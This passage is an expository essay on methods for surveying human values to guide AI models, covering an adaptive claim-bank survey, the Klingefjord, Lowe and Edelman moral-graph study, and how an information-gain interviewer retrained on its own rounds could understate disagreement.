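In a second study, 319 Latino Americans submitted negative claims they had heard about the political parties and rated the accuracy of claims in the bank. The claims they rated most accurate came from other participants, not from the fact-checking sites that Velez had used to start the bank.

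To correct for the uneven selection, Velez used weights like Farquhar and colleagues' and gave each item at least a 1% chance of being selected. Some bias may remain, because every respondent also rates her own submission and presumably thinks it important. Any such bias matters most for topics with few ratings, and Velez reports importance averages only for topics with at least 50.

For measuring values, the bigger problem is that the algorithm favors items with high average ratings. If everyone rates "not betraying a friend" at 5, the algorithm will keep showing that item even though the answers reveal no differences between people. If half of respondents rate "reporting a relative's crime" at 5 and the other half at 1, the item averages 3 and will soon almost disappear from the survey. A bank selected this way would make a population seem to agree more than it does. Velez notes that researchers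 can choose a different objective, and that random selection may suit subjects such as personality, where the full range of answers matters. A values survey could fill the bank with respondents' submissions and then select items by EIG.

### The moral-graph study

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collected people's values to guide AI models, but did not calculate any question's information gain. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three messages to a chatbot and considered how the chatbot should respond. One message was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

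GPT-4 then interviewed the participant. It could ask what she pays attention to in similar choices, what a rule she mentioned is meant to protect, when she had lived by the value herself, or whom she admires for it. It used her answers to write a "values card", a short list of the things she attends to when she acts on that value. She could edit the card until she was satisfied. The interview was meant to uncover the values behind slogans. Two people who both say "honesty" may attend to different things, and someone who begins with "Abortion is murder" may end up describing a concern that her opponents recognize.

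Next, each participant read three stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second, building a moral graph. They ranked the values in this graph with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which passes support along the links. If some people judge B wiser than A and others judge C wiser than B, the first group's votes also count toward C.

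The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links. The graph had only one small cycle, in which each value was judged wiser than the last. Nearly all participants (97%) arrived at a values card, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. In the abortion scenario, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more people took part. The researchers see this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming experts in advance.

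Those results show that participants liked the process, but they are weaker evidence about what Americans value. 500 people with three stories each could cast at most 1,500 votes, or 15 per link on average. The program also picked stories close to each participant's own value, so the voters on a link were not a random sample of the participants. In addition, a 55% majority creates the same link as a 95% majority.

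Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging because they want the graph to capture moral learning instead of the typical opinion. A developer could use the graph to decide which values an AI model should follow in a given situation, but not to estimate how many people hold them.

Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which makes them work like leading questions. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the result and that they don't know how easily a convincing story sways people. They also had not yet trained a model on the graph.

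### When one round trains the next interviewer

A developer may want to repeat the survey with the updated model as the interviewer. The model would then choose questions based on what it learned from the previous round, and it may stop asking about values that it wrongly treats as settled.

This could happen in the example population. Suppose each person gets one loyalty question per round, and the developer uses the spread of the individual estimates as the prior for the next round. The standard deviation of people's true loyalty stays at 1 throughout.

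| Round | Standard deviation of the prior | EIG of a loyalty question, in bits | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.05 | – |

By round 4, an interviewer that starts with a prior of 1 for care and selects questions only by EIG would ask 15 questions about care before asking one about loyalty. In a short interview it would never ask about loyalty, and the developer would conclude that almost everyone cares about loyalty to the same degree.

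A hierarchical model would prevent the first three steps, because it recovers the true spread even from one answer per person. But it can't help once the interviewer stops asking questions, because there are no new answers to fit. An interviewer with a correct estimate of the population's average would also miss a later change in people's values. For example, Fukuda and Inoue's model assumes that preferences stay constant, so the expected information gain from asking again shrinks as its estimates become more precise.

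A language model could create the feedback loop without an explicit prior if training on one round makes its descriptions of possible respondents in the next round too similar to each other. In a second round of the moral-graph study, a model trained on the first graph might also write more persuasive stories for the values that participants favored in the first round.

None of the studies in this section tests for such a loop. *Whom to Query for What* replayed old answers, Velez's surveys covered different subjects, and Klingefjord and colleagues report only one round. In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people in a second round to the original or the updated interviewer. Everyone would also answer a few anchor items about each value, and researchers would check whether the updated interviewer reported less disagreement than those items showed.
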